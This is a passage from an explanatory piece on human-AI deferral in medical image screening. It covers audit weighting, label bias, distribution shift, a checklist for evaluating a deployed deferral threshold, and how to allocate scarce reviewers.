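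Random audits repair the sample if the developer weights each labelled case by 1 divided by its probability of selection. If the clinic audits 5% of accepted photographs, it gets 400 more labels, each with a weight of 20, while each deferred photograph has a weight of 1. The estimated disease rate is

(2,000 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.05 × 20)/10,000 = 10%.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and the 2,400 labels have an effective sample size of 617. When training new replicates, the developer should resample the labelled cases as usual and keep the weights in the loss. The clinic has to record the selection probability when it makes each decision, because the threshold may change later. Without audits, accepted cases have a selection probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

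Using the reviewer's decision as the label creates another difficulty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that learned deferral requires, among other things, labels that are independent of the reviewers, which real systems often can't obtain. If doctors consistently overlook a sign of disease, a model trained on their decisions will learn to overlook it too.

Retraining can also influence which cases arrive next. Fraudsters, for instance, change their methods in response to what a bank detects. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new mix of inputs doesn't depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a version for "feedback covariate shift", where the new mix does depend on that data. This version still assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, but a fraudster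 may well change that relation.

### Judging a system in use

Someone judging a deployed trigger should start with the evidence that requires the fewest assumptions:

1. Ask for the error rate in recent random audits of accepted cases, with missed disease and false alarms counted separately. If the clinic doesn't audit, its other statistics can't rule out concept shift.
2. Compare deployed inputs with training inputs, for example with a classifier that tries to tell them apart. If it does so easily, find out what has changed before trusting any reweighted threshold.
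3. Check that the threshold comes from held-out patients, with the current model and the same number of replicates as the deployed system.
4. Compare the bootstrap spread with a single model's output probability at the same deferral rate. If the spread finds no more errors, the replicates may not be worth their cost.
5. Find out whether the developer resampled whole patients or single photographs, particularly if the threshold is an absolute one.
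6. Ask which labels the developer uses for retraining and whether the clinic has recorded their selection probabilities.
7. Look at the busiest days and find out what happened to deferred cases that nobody had time to read.

The last check matters because a shift often increases deferrals just when the model has become less reliable. If the clinic above suddenly has 110 deferred photographs a day and time to review only 50, it can raise the threshold so that the model decides the other 60. But the clinic had considered those cases too uncertain for the model. If the model gets 30% of them wrong, that adds 18 wrong decisions a day.

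The clinic should first look for a cause it can remove. If a dirty lens is blurring the photographs, cleaning the lens and retaking the photographs is better than asking doctors to read the blurred ones. If patients can safely wait, the remaining cases can go into a queue, but a queue that grows by 60 a day soon becomes unworkable. Before the system goes into use, the clinic should agree on a cautious default for patients who can't wait, such as referral for a full eye examination.

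When reviewers are scarce, they should get the cases where they improve most on the model, which are not always those where the model is least confident. For example, a reviewer might have time for only one of two cases. On the first, the model has a 55% chance of being right and she has a 60% chance. On the second, the model has a 70% chance and she has a 95% chance. Giving her the first case, where the model is less certain, yields 1.30 correct decisions on average across both cases, while giving her the second yields 1.50. Pearson's system makes this calculation for a whole batch at once, within each reviewer's limit for that batch. *FiFAR* (2023) tests similar methods on fraud alerts in 300 scenarios, using the predictions of 50 simulated analysts, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose among several experts. After a shift, estimates of who is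 likely to be right become less reliable, so reviewers should still spend some of their time on cases that look unfamiliar.

A clinic overloaded with deferred cases should still reserve those 10 readings for audits. Otherwise, it would stop measuring the model's errors when they are most likely to be rising. If the overload continues, the clinic should stop letting the model decide alone for the affected camera or group of patients until it has enough new labels to retrain the model and set a new threshold.
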